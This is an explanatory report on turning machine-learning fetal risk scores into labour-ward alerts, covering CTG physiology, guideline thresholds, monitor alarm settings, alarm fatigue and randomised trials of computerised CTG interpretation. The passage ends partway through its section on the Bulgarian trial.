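# Turning continuous AI risk scores into alerts during labour: thresholds, alert segments and false alarms in electronic fetal monitoring

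## What is monitored during labour and what an alert is meant to do

Electronic fetal monitoring continuously records a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour, producing a cardiotocograph (CTG). Hospitals adopted it in the 1960s, hoping to detect a fetus short of oxygen early enough to prevent death or brain injury. *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), a guideline from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), reports that nearly 90% of women in labour in the United States now have it. *Exploring the potential cost-effectiveness of a new computerised decision support tool* (Campbell, Ratushnyak and colleagues, 2024) puts the British share at around 60%. Midwives, nurses and doctors read the CTG by eye. Software can also read it, and machine-learning models can turn it into a continuous estimate of risk, but staff still need to know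 when to act on that estimate. Someone has to decide which values should trigger an alert, based on how labour affects the fetus and what staff can do in response.

### How labour interrupts the oxygen supply

The fetus takes its oxygen from the mother's blood through the placenta and the umbilical cord. Each contraction squeezes the vessels that feed the placenta, and sometimes the cord, so the supply drops until the uterus relaxes. *Fetal Cardiac Function in Early Labour and Intrapartum Outcomes* reports that blood flow through the uterus and placenta falls by about 60%, and the oxygen pressure in the fetus's arteries by about 25%. Contractions come roughly twice in ten minutes during the first stage of labour, while the cervix opens, and four or five times in ten minutes after that, according to *Fetal autonomic responses inferred from heart rate variability during recurrent decelerations*.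 At the slower rate, the supply drops about 120 times in ten hours of labour. Giussani (2016) points out in *Labouring on decelerations* that every baby technically goes through some degree of asphyxia during birth.

Nearly all fetuses cope with the drops in oxygen during labour. Fetal haemoglobin binds oxygen more tightly than adult haemoglobin, shunts steer oxygen-rich blood to the organs that most need it, and the heart muscle has a large capacity to work without oxygen. *Is It Time to Redefine Fetal Decelerations in Cardiotocography?* compares the result to life on Mount Everest. When oxygen falls further during a contraction, the peripheral chemoreflex slows the heart, presumably to cut the heart's own oxygen needs. It then narrows blood vessels elsewhere, which keeps blood flowing to the heart, brain and adrenal glands. The slowing appears on the CTG as a dip, or deceleration. The most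 common worrying-looking mark on the recording is therefore primarily a sign that a defence is working, which largely explains why false alarms are so hard to avoid.

The defence has limits, because the fetus cannot recover between contractions if they come too close together or the placenta works poorly. Its tissues then run short of oxygen and start making energy without it, which produces lactic acid. When there is more acid than the blood's buffers can neutralise, the blood becomes abnormally acidic, a condition called metabolic acidaemia. (A build-up of carbon dioxide also acidifies the blood, and studies often do not separate the two.) If the shortage of oxygen continues, the heart pumps less, blood pressure falls and the brain loses its blood flow, according to *Increased variability of fetal heart rate during labour*. The resulting brain injury is called hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy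 (HIE). *Time-surrogate variables enhance the association between cardiotocographic features and intrapartum hypoxic-ischemic encephalopathy* (Vargas-Calixto, Kuzniewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of infants with moderate to severe HIE die or have permanent neurological impairments.

### How often it goes wrong

No instrument measures the oxygen in the fetal brain continuously during labour. Clinicians usually learn whether a fetus was acidaemic only from cord blood taken at birth, and the proportion counted as acidaemic depends on the pH threshold. *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia* (Varisco, Steyde and colleagues, 2026) reports a pH below 7.20 in 7–9% of newborns, below 7.10 in 1–3%, and below 7.00 in 0.26–1.3%. The strictest common definition requires both a pH below 7.00 and a base deficit (a measure of how far acid has used up the blood's buffers) of at least 12 mmol/L,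 which about 14 newborns in 10,000 meet.

HIE is also rare. *The Potential Clinical Relevance of Necrosis–Necroptosis Pathways for Hypoxic–Ischaemic Encephalopathy* gives a rate of 1–3 per 1,000 term births in high-income countries and 10–20 per 1,000 in low- and middle-income countries. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues counted 304 cases in 174,186 births at Californian hospitals, or 1.7 per 1,000. At that rate, a unit with 3,000 monitored births a year would have about five cases. The number of cases may be falling in some places. MNSI, the programme that investigates serious harm in English maternity care, received reports of 248 babies with confirmed severe brain injury in 2020/21 and 138 in 2024/25, though the birth rate also fell.

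Acidaemia and HIE overlap only partly. The Californian data include another 2,636 babies with a cord pH below 7.00 or a base deficit of at least 10 mmol/L who did not have HIE, nearly nine for every baby with HIE. Georgieva, Abry and colleagues (2019) also note in *Computer-based intrapartum fetal monitoring and beyond* that some newborns with brain injury have normal cord gases. A system that predicts pH perfectly would therefore still flag many babies who turn out well and miss a few with brain injury.

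Staff also cannot limit monitoring to women with known risk factors. In one study that ACOG cites, 63% of term pregnancies with fetal asphyxia had none before labour.

### The two signals and the features staff read

An ultrasound transducer on the mother's abdomen picks up the movement of the fetal heart, and the monitor converts it into beats per minute. A second, pressure-sensitive transducer on the abdomen records how often the uterus contracts and for how long. Once the membranes have ruptured, staff can instead attach a fine spiral wire to the fetal scalp to read the heart's electrical signal. This gives a cleaner recording but carries a small risk of scalp injury, so ACOG advises against doing it routinely.

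The ultrasound signal drops out when the mother or baby moves, and it sometimes picks up the wrong heartbeat. During pushing, the mother's pulse can rise into the fetal range. In one study, the recorded heart rate rose with contractions, a pattern typical of a mother's pulse, 12% of the time with external monitors and 4% of the time with scalp electrodes. The difference suggests that the external monitors were recording the mother's pulse in about 8% of cases. A model would still produce a risk score from such a recording.

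Staff look for four things in the heart rate:

- **Baseline:** the average rate over ten minutes, leaving out temporary rises and dips. The normal range is 110 to 160 beats per minute.
- **Variability:** the height of the small, irregular swings around the baseline. The brain drives these through the nerves to the heart, so their disappearance is a bad sign, although sleep and opioids also flatten them.
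- **Accelerations:** rises of at least 15 beats per minute for at least 15 seconds. They are reassuring.
- **Decelerations:** dips of about the same size and length. An early deceleration mirrors the contraction and is harmless. A late one reaches its lowest point after the contraction has peaked. A variable one is abrupt, changes shape from one contraction to the next, and usually comes from pressure on the cord.

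NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, grades three of these features and the contractions by colour. It treats accelerations separately, as a sign of health.

| Feature | White | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Fewer than 5 in 10 minutes | 5 or more in 10 minutes, or one lasting 2 minutes or longer | – |
| Baseline (beats per minute) | Stable, 110–160 | 100–109, or a rise of 20 or more since labour began or since the last hourly review, or impossible to determine | Below 100 or above 160 |
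| Variability (beats per minute) | 5–25 | Below 5 for 30–50 minutes, or above 25 for up to 10 minutes | Below 5 for over 50 minutes, above 25 for over 10 minutes, or a smooth wave |
| Decelerations | None, early, or variable without worrying traits | Variable with worrying traits: with most contractions for under 30 minutes, or with fewer for over 30 minutes | Variable with worrying traits, with most contractions, for over 30 minutes; any late deceleration; any dip of 3 minutes or more |

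A recording is "suspicious" if it has one amber feature and "pathological" if it has one red feature or two amber ones. NICE still revises these criteria. According to its *Update information* (2022), a log that runs to March 2026, every late deceleration became a red feature only in November 2025. Several criteria also depend on duration. For example, low variability is amber at 40 minutes and red at 60. Software that groups high scores into alerts needs similar rules about duration.

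American practice sorts recordings into category I (normal), category III (abnormal) and category II (everything else). Category III makes up less than 1% of recordings, and it identified only 12% of the 24 acidaemic babies in a small study. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues note that over 80% of recordings are neither clearly reassuring nor clearly a sign of oxygen shortage. Most of the work of interpreting recordings is in this middle group, where the guidance is vaguest.

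### How much readers disagree

Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines* (Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues, 2025), six midwives in Parma classified the last hour of 100 recordings from labours that ended in operative birth. They rated each one normal, suspicious or pathological under an international guideline, with a kappa of 0.35. Kappa was 0.20 for variability alone and 0.48 for decelerations, which only four of the six classified. The three junior midwives agreed with each other much more (0.55) than the three senior ones did (0.18), perhaps because juniors keep closer to the written rules.

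Other studies have found results similar to Parma's. *Reliability and agreement in intrapartum fetal heart rate monitoring interpretation* (Engelhart, Brurberg and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 articles covering 577 readers and 6,315 recordings. It found wide variation, with better agreement on single features than on the overall class. Agreement on a single feature can still be very poor. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* cites a study with a kappa of 0.75 for the baseline but 0.01 for variability. Georgieva and colleagues showed five clinicians 20 recordings, chosen because computer methods had disagreed about them or misclassified them. All five clinicians agreed on only five of the recordings.

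Clinicians also often misjudge the recordings. In *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, Ben M’Barek, Ben M’Barek and colleagues (2024) asked 120 clinicians to predict from the last 45 minutes before birth whether cord pH would be below 7.15, as it was in half of the 100 cases. They were right 58% of the time. They did well on the worst cases (80% right when pH was below 6.98) but worse than chance when pH was between 7.05 and 7.13 (44%). The study reports 82% agreement, far higher than the Parma figure, but it compares the majority answer of each profession, which smooths out individual disagreement. Software gives the same recording the same score every time, but that score can still be wrong.

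### What staff can do, and what it costs when nothing was wrong

An alert can first bring someone to look at the recording and at the woman. When nothing is wrong, the false alarm takes up a few minutes and adds slightly to alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many such alarms.

Staff next try to restore the oxygen supply while labour continues. Turning the woman off her back can relieve pressure on blood vessels and the cord, and doing so needlessly causes her little more than some discomfort. If contractions are too frequent, staff reduce or stop oxytocin, the drug that starts or strengthens labour, and may give a drug such as terbutaline to relax the uterus. Doing this needlessly can slow labour, so ACOG wants staff to first try all the measures that do not stall it.

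The same alert can lead to different treatment in the United States and England because the two guidelines differ on fluids. ACOG recommends an intravenous bolus among the first measures and lists amnioinfusion (running fluid into the womb) for cord compression. NICE advises against amnioinfusion for this purpose and reserves intravenous fluids for women with low blood pressure or signs of sepsis. Both advise against giving the mother oxygen to help the baby.

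These gentler measures may spare some women an operation. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* (Devoe, 2025) describes a study in which 4.0% of 400 women had emergency operative births when staff used a risk score to prompt these measures, compared with 17.3% of 400 women whose staff did not use the score. Devoe works on the score, however, and the study was observational. Every baby in it was also healthy, so it cannot show whether the approach prevents injury.

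If doubt remains, staff can stimulate the fetal scalp with a finger and watch for an acceleration, though a Cochrane review found no clear evidence that the test is safe or effective. The last resort is to deliver the baby quickly, with forceps or a vacuum cup if a vaginal birth is feasible and by caesarean if not. A mistake at this point has serious consequences. In randomised trials, continuous CTG raised the caesarean rate by 63% and instrumental births by 15% compared with listening to the fetal heart at intervals. It also halved newborn seizures, but had no demonstrable effect on deaths or cerebral palsy. In the United States, 27.3% of first caesareans are done because of a worrying fetal heart rate. A caesarean also affects later pregnancies, because it is one of the reasons NICE gives for offering continuous CTG in the next labour.

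Campbell and colleagues modelled the benefit of more accurate alerts in England, where about 329,000 term labours are monitored each year. In their model, a modest gain in accuracy would avoid about 10,000 unneeded alerts and 2,400 emergency caesareans.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 labours end in fetal compromise, and that software issues alerts as follows (the numbers are invented):

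| | Compromise | No compromise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| No alert | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of affected labours that had an alert (12/20, or 60%). **Specificity** is the share of unaffected labours that had no alert (882/980, or 90%). The **false-positive rate** is the share of unaffected labours that had an alert (98/980, or 10%). **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts followed by compromise (12/110, or about 11%). It falls as compromise becomes rarer, even if the other three measures stay the same.

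Each case here is a whole labour. If each case were a 20-minute stretch of recording, a ten-hour labour would have thirty chances of a false positive, and a 10% false positive rate would mean something quite different to the staff on duty.

Results from real labours look worse. Campbell and colleagues used records of 22,833 monitored term labours in Oxford, including 101 with severely compromised babies. They counted an "alert" whenever staff carried out an operative birth mainly because they suspected fetal compromise. There were alerts for 38 of the 101 compromised babies (sensitivity 38%) and none for 19,748 of the other 22,732 (specificity 87%), so 38 of 3,022 alerts were correct, or about one in eighty. This figure somewhat understates the staff's accuracy, because it counts as false positives an unknown number of babies whom a timely caesarean saved from injury.

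### From signal to outcome

The monitor records the signal, and a model converts each stretch of it, called an epoch, into a risk score. An epoch that scores above the threshold counts as high-risk. The software joins consecutive high-risk epochs into one alert segment, so that staff receive one alert for the whole episode. Staff may or may not respond to the alert, and the outcome is the baby's condition at birth.

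A ten-hour labour can be divided into thirty 20-minute epochs. If the scores are above the threshold in the nineteenth, twentieth and twenty-first, those epochs form one segment, from six to seven hours into labour. A rule that alerts the midwife at the first high score does so at six hours and twenty minutes, because the model needs the complete epoch before it can score it. A rule that requires two high scores in a row produces the alert at six hours and forty minutes. During a slow deterioration, either alert may leave time to stop the oxytocin and see whether the fetal heart rate recovers. Both are too slow for a sudden collapse, because NICE calls for urgent obstetric review once the heart rate has been down for three minutes, and for a rapid birth if it has not recovered by nine.

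## How well the alarms built into fetal monitors perform

Fetal monitors have built-in alarms that work much more simply than a risk score. If the fetal heart rate stays above an upper limit or below a lower limit for longer than a preset delay, the displayed rate flashes and a tone sounds. The alarm does not take into account contractions or how the heart rate behaved an hour earlier.

Without a delay, the alarm would sound whenever a deceleration briefly took the rate below the lower limit. Manufacturers have chosen very different delays, according to Philips's *Instructions for Use Avalon Fetal Monitor* (2020), GE's *Corometrics 250cx Series Maternal/Fetal Monitors* (2019) and Edan's *F Series Fetal & Maternal Monitor User Manual*.

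| | Philips Avalon | GE Corometrics 250cx | Edan F Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit (beats per minute) | 110 | Staff choose | 110 |
| Delay below the limit | 4 minutes | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Upper limit (beats per minute) | 160 or 170 | Staff choose | 160 |
| Delay above the limit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |

The Philips and Edan figures are factory settings, which hospitals can change. Philips has two upper limits because its manual gives 170 in the specifications but 160 in the appendix of default settings.

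If a fetus's heart rate dropped below 110 for 40 seconds with every contraction, and there were four contractions every ten minutes, the Edan monitor would sound 24 times an hour. The GE monitor would do the same if staff had set its lower limit to 110, but the Philips monitor would not sound at all.

If the heart rate drops to 70 and stays there, the Edan monitor sounds after 10 seconds, the GE monitor after 30 seconds and the Philips monitor after four minutes. NICE calls for urgent obstetric review after three minutes, so staff who relied on the Philips alarm would start that review a minute late. They can shorten the Philips delay to as little as 10 seconds, but then they would also get the 24 alarms an hour. The Edan delay can't be set above 30 seconds, so it can't filter out those 40-second dips.

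Some worrying changes never cross an alarm limit. The alarm stays silent if the baseline is 150 and each contraction for more than half an hour brings a late deceleration to 120. It also stays silent if the heart rate stays at 140 for an hour with almost no variability. NICE counts both patterns as red features. Software that assesses the whole recording can look for them, which a limit alarm cannot do at any setting.

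### Signal loss and the wrong heartbeat

Monitors have a separate alarm for signal loss. On the Philips monitor, staff can choose a delay of 10 to 30 seconds before the alarm sounds. The GE alarm sounds after 75 seconds if the signal disappears completely, after five minutes if 70% of it is missing and after ten minutes if 65% is missing. On these figures, a GE recording could lack half its signal indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

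It is harder to detect when a monitor is picking up the mother's heartbeat instead of the fetus's, because a maternal pulse of 120 is well within the fetal limits. The Philips monitor therefore compares the heart rates from its different sensors. If the maternal and fetal rates persistently match, it prints a question mark on the recording and, at the factory setting, immediately sounds a coincidence alarm. This comparison can work only if staff are also recording the mother's pulse. Philips also tells staff to confirm by other means that the fetus is alive before they start monitoring, since a mother's heart rate can produce patterns that look like fetal accelerations and decelerations.

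ECRI's *Evaluation* (2010), a US patient-safety organisation's review of one of the Avalon monitors, found that the monitor could detect matching heart rates but had limited ability to show them to the user.

### What happens after an alarm sounds

Philips gives fetal heart-rate alarms yellow priority, below the red priority it uses for emergencies such as a severe fall in the mother's oxygen level. Edan also ranks them as medium priority, and staff cannot change this ranking. By default, the Philips alarm keeps sounding until someone acknowledges it, even if the heart rate has already recovered. A brief dip that lasts longer than the alarm delay can therefore bring a midwife to the room after the dip has ended.

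Pressing the silence key once acknowledges every active alarm. If the heart rate is still low, the message stays on the screen without sound, and a reminder follows only if the hospital has turned reminders on. Staff can also pause all alarms, for two minutes by default or indefinitely if the hospital allows it. ECRI thought the monitor handled alarms well overall, but warned that the way it silenced and disabled them could lead staff to overlook a problem.

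Many labour wards also show the recordings and alarms at a central station. Northern Light Health's *Responding to Alerts* (2025), instructions for staff at a US hospital group, describes a screen with a border that is red for an alert about the patient, yellow for a disconnected device and grey for a poor signal. Staff can acknowledge an alert with one click, though the instructions recommend adding a note.

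Staff can miss a problem even when the recordings are on a central screen. AHRQ PSNet's *Monitoring Fetal Health*, a case report on a US government patient-safety site, describes a ward where two nurses had the job of watching recordings from 16 rooms, each in its own small window. Both missed the abnormal recordings and said they "just didn't see the bad tracings". The obstetrician was busy with another complicated birth. Wards therefore have good reason to want an alarm, even if the existing ones work badly.

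### No one knows how accurate they are

Simpson, Lyndon and Davidson reviewed the alerts and alarms that American labour nurses encounter in *Patient Safety Implications of Electronic Alerts and Alarms* (2016). They found no standard settings across manufacturers and no agreement among professional organisations on what they should be. They also found no data on the alarms' sensitivity or specificity, and no evidence that the alarms made care safer or less safe. A press release from AWHONN, the nurses' association whose journal published the review, adds that nurses may not know the preset limits on the monitor they are using (*Lack of Standardized Alarm Parameters in Clinical Settings*, 2016).

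No published study since then appears to have counted fetal heart-rate alarms on a labour ward or checked them against the baby's condition at birth. The monitors' own records are of little use for such a study. The Philips monitor, for instance, keeps a list of the last 300 alarms but deletes it when staff discharge the patient.

The later counts from labour wards concern the mother's vital signs. *Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* (Klumpner, Kountanis and colleagues, 2018) reports on software that paged staff about abnormal readings in 64 rooms. Over 91 days the software sent doctors 947 pages, one every 2.3 hours. In a sample of 34 rooms, the unfiltered readings met standard warning criteria 13,671 times, once every 9.6 minutes. That is only about four or five times a day per room, but it would be a lot for one doctor covering all 34.

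Kern-Goldberger, Nicholls, Plastino and colleagues (2023) tested a guideline for monitoring low-risk women less often in *The impact of an intervention to improve intrapartum maternal vital sign monitoring*. Alarms fell from 14.3 to 10.5 per patient, with no difference in severe illness among the mothers, according to *Maternity ward reduces alarm fatigue*, a summary from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Neither source shows how often fetal alarms sound or how often they are correct.

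Even without such data, arithmetic puts a ceiling on how well a fetal alarm can do. Let *p* be the share of labours that end in fetal compromise and *a* the share in which the alarm sounds at least once. Counting each labour once, the positive predictive value is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / *a*

Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so the positive predictive value cannot exceed *p*/*a*, the proportion of newborns with acidaemia divided by the proportion of labours in which the alarm sounds. About 14 newborns in 10,000 meet the strictest definition of acidaemia, a pH below 7.00. If the alarm sounded in half of all labours (an invented figure), at most 0.28% of those labours, or about one in 360, could end in acidaemia. The real figure would be lower because no alarm detects every case. Some alarms may still be useful in other ways, such as prompting a midwife to turn the woman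 onto her side.

### Alarm fatigue

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes alarm fatigue as desensitisation, in which staff exposed to enough false or irrelevant alarms start to hear them as background noise. They may then silence an alarm without checking the patient, or turn it off permanently. In the best-known case, which became public in 2010, a patient in an American hospital died after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

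The experimental evidence is weaker than the anecdotes suggest. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018), 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins in a simulator. Half faced 18 alarms at the default settings, and the other half faced 11 after the researchers removed seven that needed no action. The first group dealt with 69% of the alarms, while the second dealt with 87% and made fewer errors.

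The two percentages are not comparable, because the first group faced ten alarms that needed no action and the second faced only three. Both groups also faced the same eight alarms that did need action. Staff who ignored some of the alarms that needed no action would have lowered their score without putting the patient at risk. The study does not report how many of the other eight each group missed, which is what matters for safety. It also tested people in a single session, whereas alarm fatigue is supposed to build up over many shifts.

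*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* covers 396,011 alarms recorded at three Swedish hospitals over two months, about 85% of them technical. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most urgent clinical alarms and 132 seconds to confirm the next level down. They took longer when there were more alarms. The study estimates that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the response to the most urgent alarms, but about 21 seconds to the response to the others. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider most serious. If midwives do the same, frequent alarms could delay their response to fetal heart-rate alarms, which manufacturers rank as medium priority. However, an hour with more alarms is probably also a busier hour, so the delay may partly reflect staff having more to do.

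Frequent alarms may also harm staff. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75–79% of intensive-care nurses reported stress and disturbed sleep related to alarms.

The main evidence from labour wards is what nurses report. In *False alarms and overmonitoring* (2019), Simpson and Lyndon held focus groups with labour nurses and with nurses from adult and neonatal intensive care, to learn whether nurses who mostly look after healthy women see alarms differently from nurses whose patients are critically ill. The groups agreed on the main points, which were that false alarms and the number of devices producing them caused alarm fatigue, and that most alarms had no clinical relevance. The nurses answered some alarms immediately, but the great majority did not affect their assessment or care.

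Focus groups suggest that labour nurses have learned to discount alarms, so they would probably distrust a new alert on the same ward at first. Focus groups can't establish how many alarms were false or whether anyone was harmed. *Reducing Alarm Fatigue in Maternal Monitoring on Labor and Delivery* (2022), a commentary, attributes alarm fatigue partly to running labour wards like intensive-care units. For example, many women have their oxygen level measured continuously, although there is no evidence that any particular frequency of monitoring prevents illness in low-risk patients.

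### Why intensive-care figures do not carry over

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using seven ECG recordings and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen signals. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false, which is a share of alarms and not a false-positive rate. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for ventricular bradycardia.

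The figure is a poor guide to how alarms perform during labour, partly because a single patient produced 45% of the alarms the nurses judged. That patient's heart's electrical signals were weak in several recordings, so the monitor kept missing beats.

A more basic problem is that "false" means something else on a labour ward. The San Francisco nurses checked whether the abnormal rhythm had really occurred. When a fetal monitor sounds at 100 beats per minute, the heart rate often is 100, and staff have to judge whether the fetus needs help. The closer comparison is with alarms that were true but needed no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the researchers found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, but only 12 of the episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. The nurses also reviewed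 only alarms that had sounded, so their results can't show how many emergencies the monitors missed.

One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had an average heart rate of 130–135, just above the upper alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the limit, and the monitor produced 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms for that patient alone. This finding probably does apply to labour, because a fetus with a baseline close to 160 could cause the same problem on a monitor with a short alarm delay, as could a risk score that hovers around its threshold.

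Articles about alarm fatigue often state that 85–99% of alarms need no action. AWHONN repeated the figure in 2016 while discussing labour wards, along with a claim that nurses face up to 1,000 alerts and alarms per shift. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had already published the 85–99% figure in a 2013 safety alert about medical devices in general. *A State of Alarm*, an article in the trade magazine *24x7*, traces it to experts convened by regulators and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, and specifically to intensive care nurses. The meeting was apparently the alarm summit that the Joint Commission dates to October 2011.

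The range is plausible for the settings studied. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that as few as 1% of alarms are clinically important on children's wards outside intensive care. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an older count by Lawless, in which staff of a children's intensive-care unit recorded 2,176 alarms in a week, and 119 (5.5%) led to a change in treatment.

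## What trials of computer-generated alerts found

Three randomised trials, which together included more than 54,000 women, have compared software that assesses the whole recording with ordinary monitoring. The two large trials, run almost entirely in the UK, found no clear benefit for babies or mothers, but a much smaller trial in Bulgaria did find one. The trials show what happened when working labour wards received computer-generated alerts, but they did not directly test a machine-learning risk score, because the software in all three was built largely on hand-written rules.

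### INFANT

INFANT tested software from K2 Medical Systems, a company that grew out of the University of Plymouth. The hospitals already used the company's Guardian system, which displays the CTG and the woman's records at the bedside without interpreting them. The added software measured signal quality and the features that staff look for by eye, then applied more than 400 rules to these measurements, according to *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues, 2021). It showed a blue alert for a mild abnormality, yellow for a moderate one and red for a severe one, but did not recommend any action.

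Earlier research gave good reasons to expect the software to help. In one study of severely asphyxiated babies, staff took an average of 91 minutes to recognise a moderate abnormality on the recording and 128 minutes to recognise a severe one. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016) also describes three studies in which the Plymouth group ran the software on old recordings. The software interpreted them as well as expert obstetricians did. In labours that had ended in stillbirth, it flagged the problem more than six hours before staff acted and more than two hours before the experts would have.

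*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that randomly assigned 47,062 women to monitoring with or without the alerts at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013. The analysis included 46,042 of them. All the women needed continuous CTG and were at least 35 weeks pregnant. The control arm had the same monitoring and bedside screen, but no alerts. Staff learned how to use the software but had no extra training in responding to abnormal recordings.

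The first main outcome was death during labour or within 28 days of birth, brain injury that needed cooling treatment, or a stay of at least 48 hours in a neonatal unit with signs of compromise at birth. It occurred in 172 of 23,263 babies in the alert arm and 171 of 23,351 in the control arm. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25. At the control arm's rate of about 7.3 affected babies per 1,000, that interval is equivalent to between 1.3 fewer and 1.8 more affected babies per 1,000.

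Neonatal unit stays, the mildest of these outcomes, accounted for 291 of the 343 affected babies, cooling for 39 and deaths for 13. The trial is therefore much less informative about severe injury. For cooling alone, the interval ran from 0.46 to 1.61, so the alerts could have halved the number of cases or increased it by more than half.

The second main outcome was development at age two, which parents scored by questionnaire. The average score was 98.0 in the alert arm and 97.2 in the control arm (adjusted difference 0.63, 95% interval −0.98 to 2.25). The researchers sent the questionnaire only to families of surviving babies who had not had the first outcome, so the comparison left out the children most likely to have been harmed during birth. Only 56% of the families replied, according to the trial's full report, *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst,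 Field and colleagues, 2018).

The alerts did not noticeably change how babies were born. The caesarean rate was 24.4% with alerts and 23.8% without, and the instrumental birth rate was 24.5% with alerts and 24.7% without. Staff carried out more fetal blood sampling, which tests a drop of blood from the fetal scalp for acidity. In the alert arm 10.3% of women had it, compared with 9.5% in the control arm (risk ratio 1.08, 99% interval 1.01 to 1.16), a difference of about eight women per 1,000.

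Repeated yellow alerts also became less common. After the trial, the researchers ran the software on the stored recordings to count the alerts that staff in the control group would have seen.

| Alert | Women with at least one (alert arm) | Median per labour, among women with any | Hourly rate, alert arm | Hourly rate, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 97.1% | 7 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Yellow | 74.5% | 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
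| Red | 10.8% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Any colour | 97.5% | 9 | 1.37 | 1.40 |

Each hourly rate covers only women who had at least one alert of that colour. About three-quarters of women in each arm had a yellow alert, but the hourly rate of yellow alerts was 13% lower when staff could see them (rate ratio 0.87, 99% interval 0.84 to 0.89). Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have responded to the first yellow alert by, for example, reducing oxytocin, which would have prevented later ones, but they had no direct evidence of this.

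At these rates, staff looking after eight monitored women would get about 11 alerts an hour, eight of them blue. Red alerts were far rarer, occurring in 10.8% of labours. But the main outcome occurred in only 0.74% of labours, so, as with monitor alarms, only a small share of labours with a red alert could have had that outcome, at most 6.8% (about one in 15). For labours with a yellow alert, the maximum is 1%.

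Many red alerts also came from errors in the recording or in how the software read it. One of the trial's investigators, an obstetrician, reviewed the last red alert in each of 473 recordings and judged 276 (58%) to be valid concerns. In 128 (27%), the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat, and in 36 (8%), the software had misread accelerations. Better detection of the maternal pulse could therefore have removed about a quarter of these alerts without changing the threshold.

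### Omniview-SisPorto

The second trial tested Omniview-SisPorto, a program developed at the University of Porto, which receives royalties from its sale. The program analyses the CTG. If staff have attached a scalp electrode, it also analyses the ST segment, a part of the fetal heart's electrical signal that can change when oxygen runs short. Ayres-de-Campos, Ugwumadu and colleagues (2010) described the trial's plan in *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis*. Unlike the INFANT researchers, they suggested responses to each alert, though staff were free to ignore the suggestions.

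| Alert | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Signal loss or maternal heart rate | The recording may be unusable | Move the ultrasound sensor, switch to a scalp electrode, or check or replace the electrode |
| ST signal loss | The electrical signal is missing | Check or replace the electrode |
| Too many contractions | The fetus may have too little time to recover | Reduce or stop oxytocin, or give a drug to relax the uterus |
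| Yellow | Not normal, but not usually linked to serious oxygen shortage | Watch closely or start ST analysis |
| Orange | Possibly some oxygen shortage | Correct the cause if possible, watch closely, start ST analysis or take a fetal blood sample |
| Red | Oxygen shortage likely | Correct the cause immediately if possible, or deliver the baby immediately |

*Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis* (Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues, 2017) compared 3,961 women who had computer analysis with alerts and 3,769 whose recordings staff read by eye, at five British hospitals. Fetal blood sampling and ST analysis were available in both groups. The main outcome, metabolic acidosis (a cord pH below 7.05 with a base deficit above 12 mmol/L), occurred in 16 babies (0.40%) with alerts and 22 (0.58%) without, a relative risk of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.31). Rates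 of operative birth, neonatal admission, brain injury and death did not differ significantly.

The result leans towards a benefit, but the trial had far too few cases to establish one. The researchers had planned for a fall from 2.8% to 1.8%, which would have meant about 168 cases among the 7,320 women they needed, but there were only 38. The 2.8% came from an earlier observational study at one of the participating hospitals, and the rate even in the trial's control arm was about a fifth of that.

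### The Bulgarian trial and the pooled estimate

Ignatov and Lutomski's 2016 trial included 720 women at a single Bulgarian hospital. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, the software scored the heart rate, its tiny fluctuations and its decelerations from 0 to 6 each, then added the scores into a total of 0 to 18. This total is closer to a running risk score than the coloured alerts in the British trials are.

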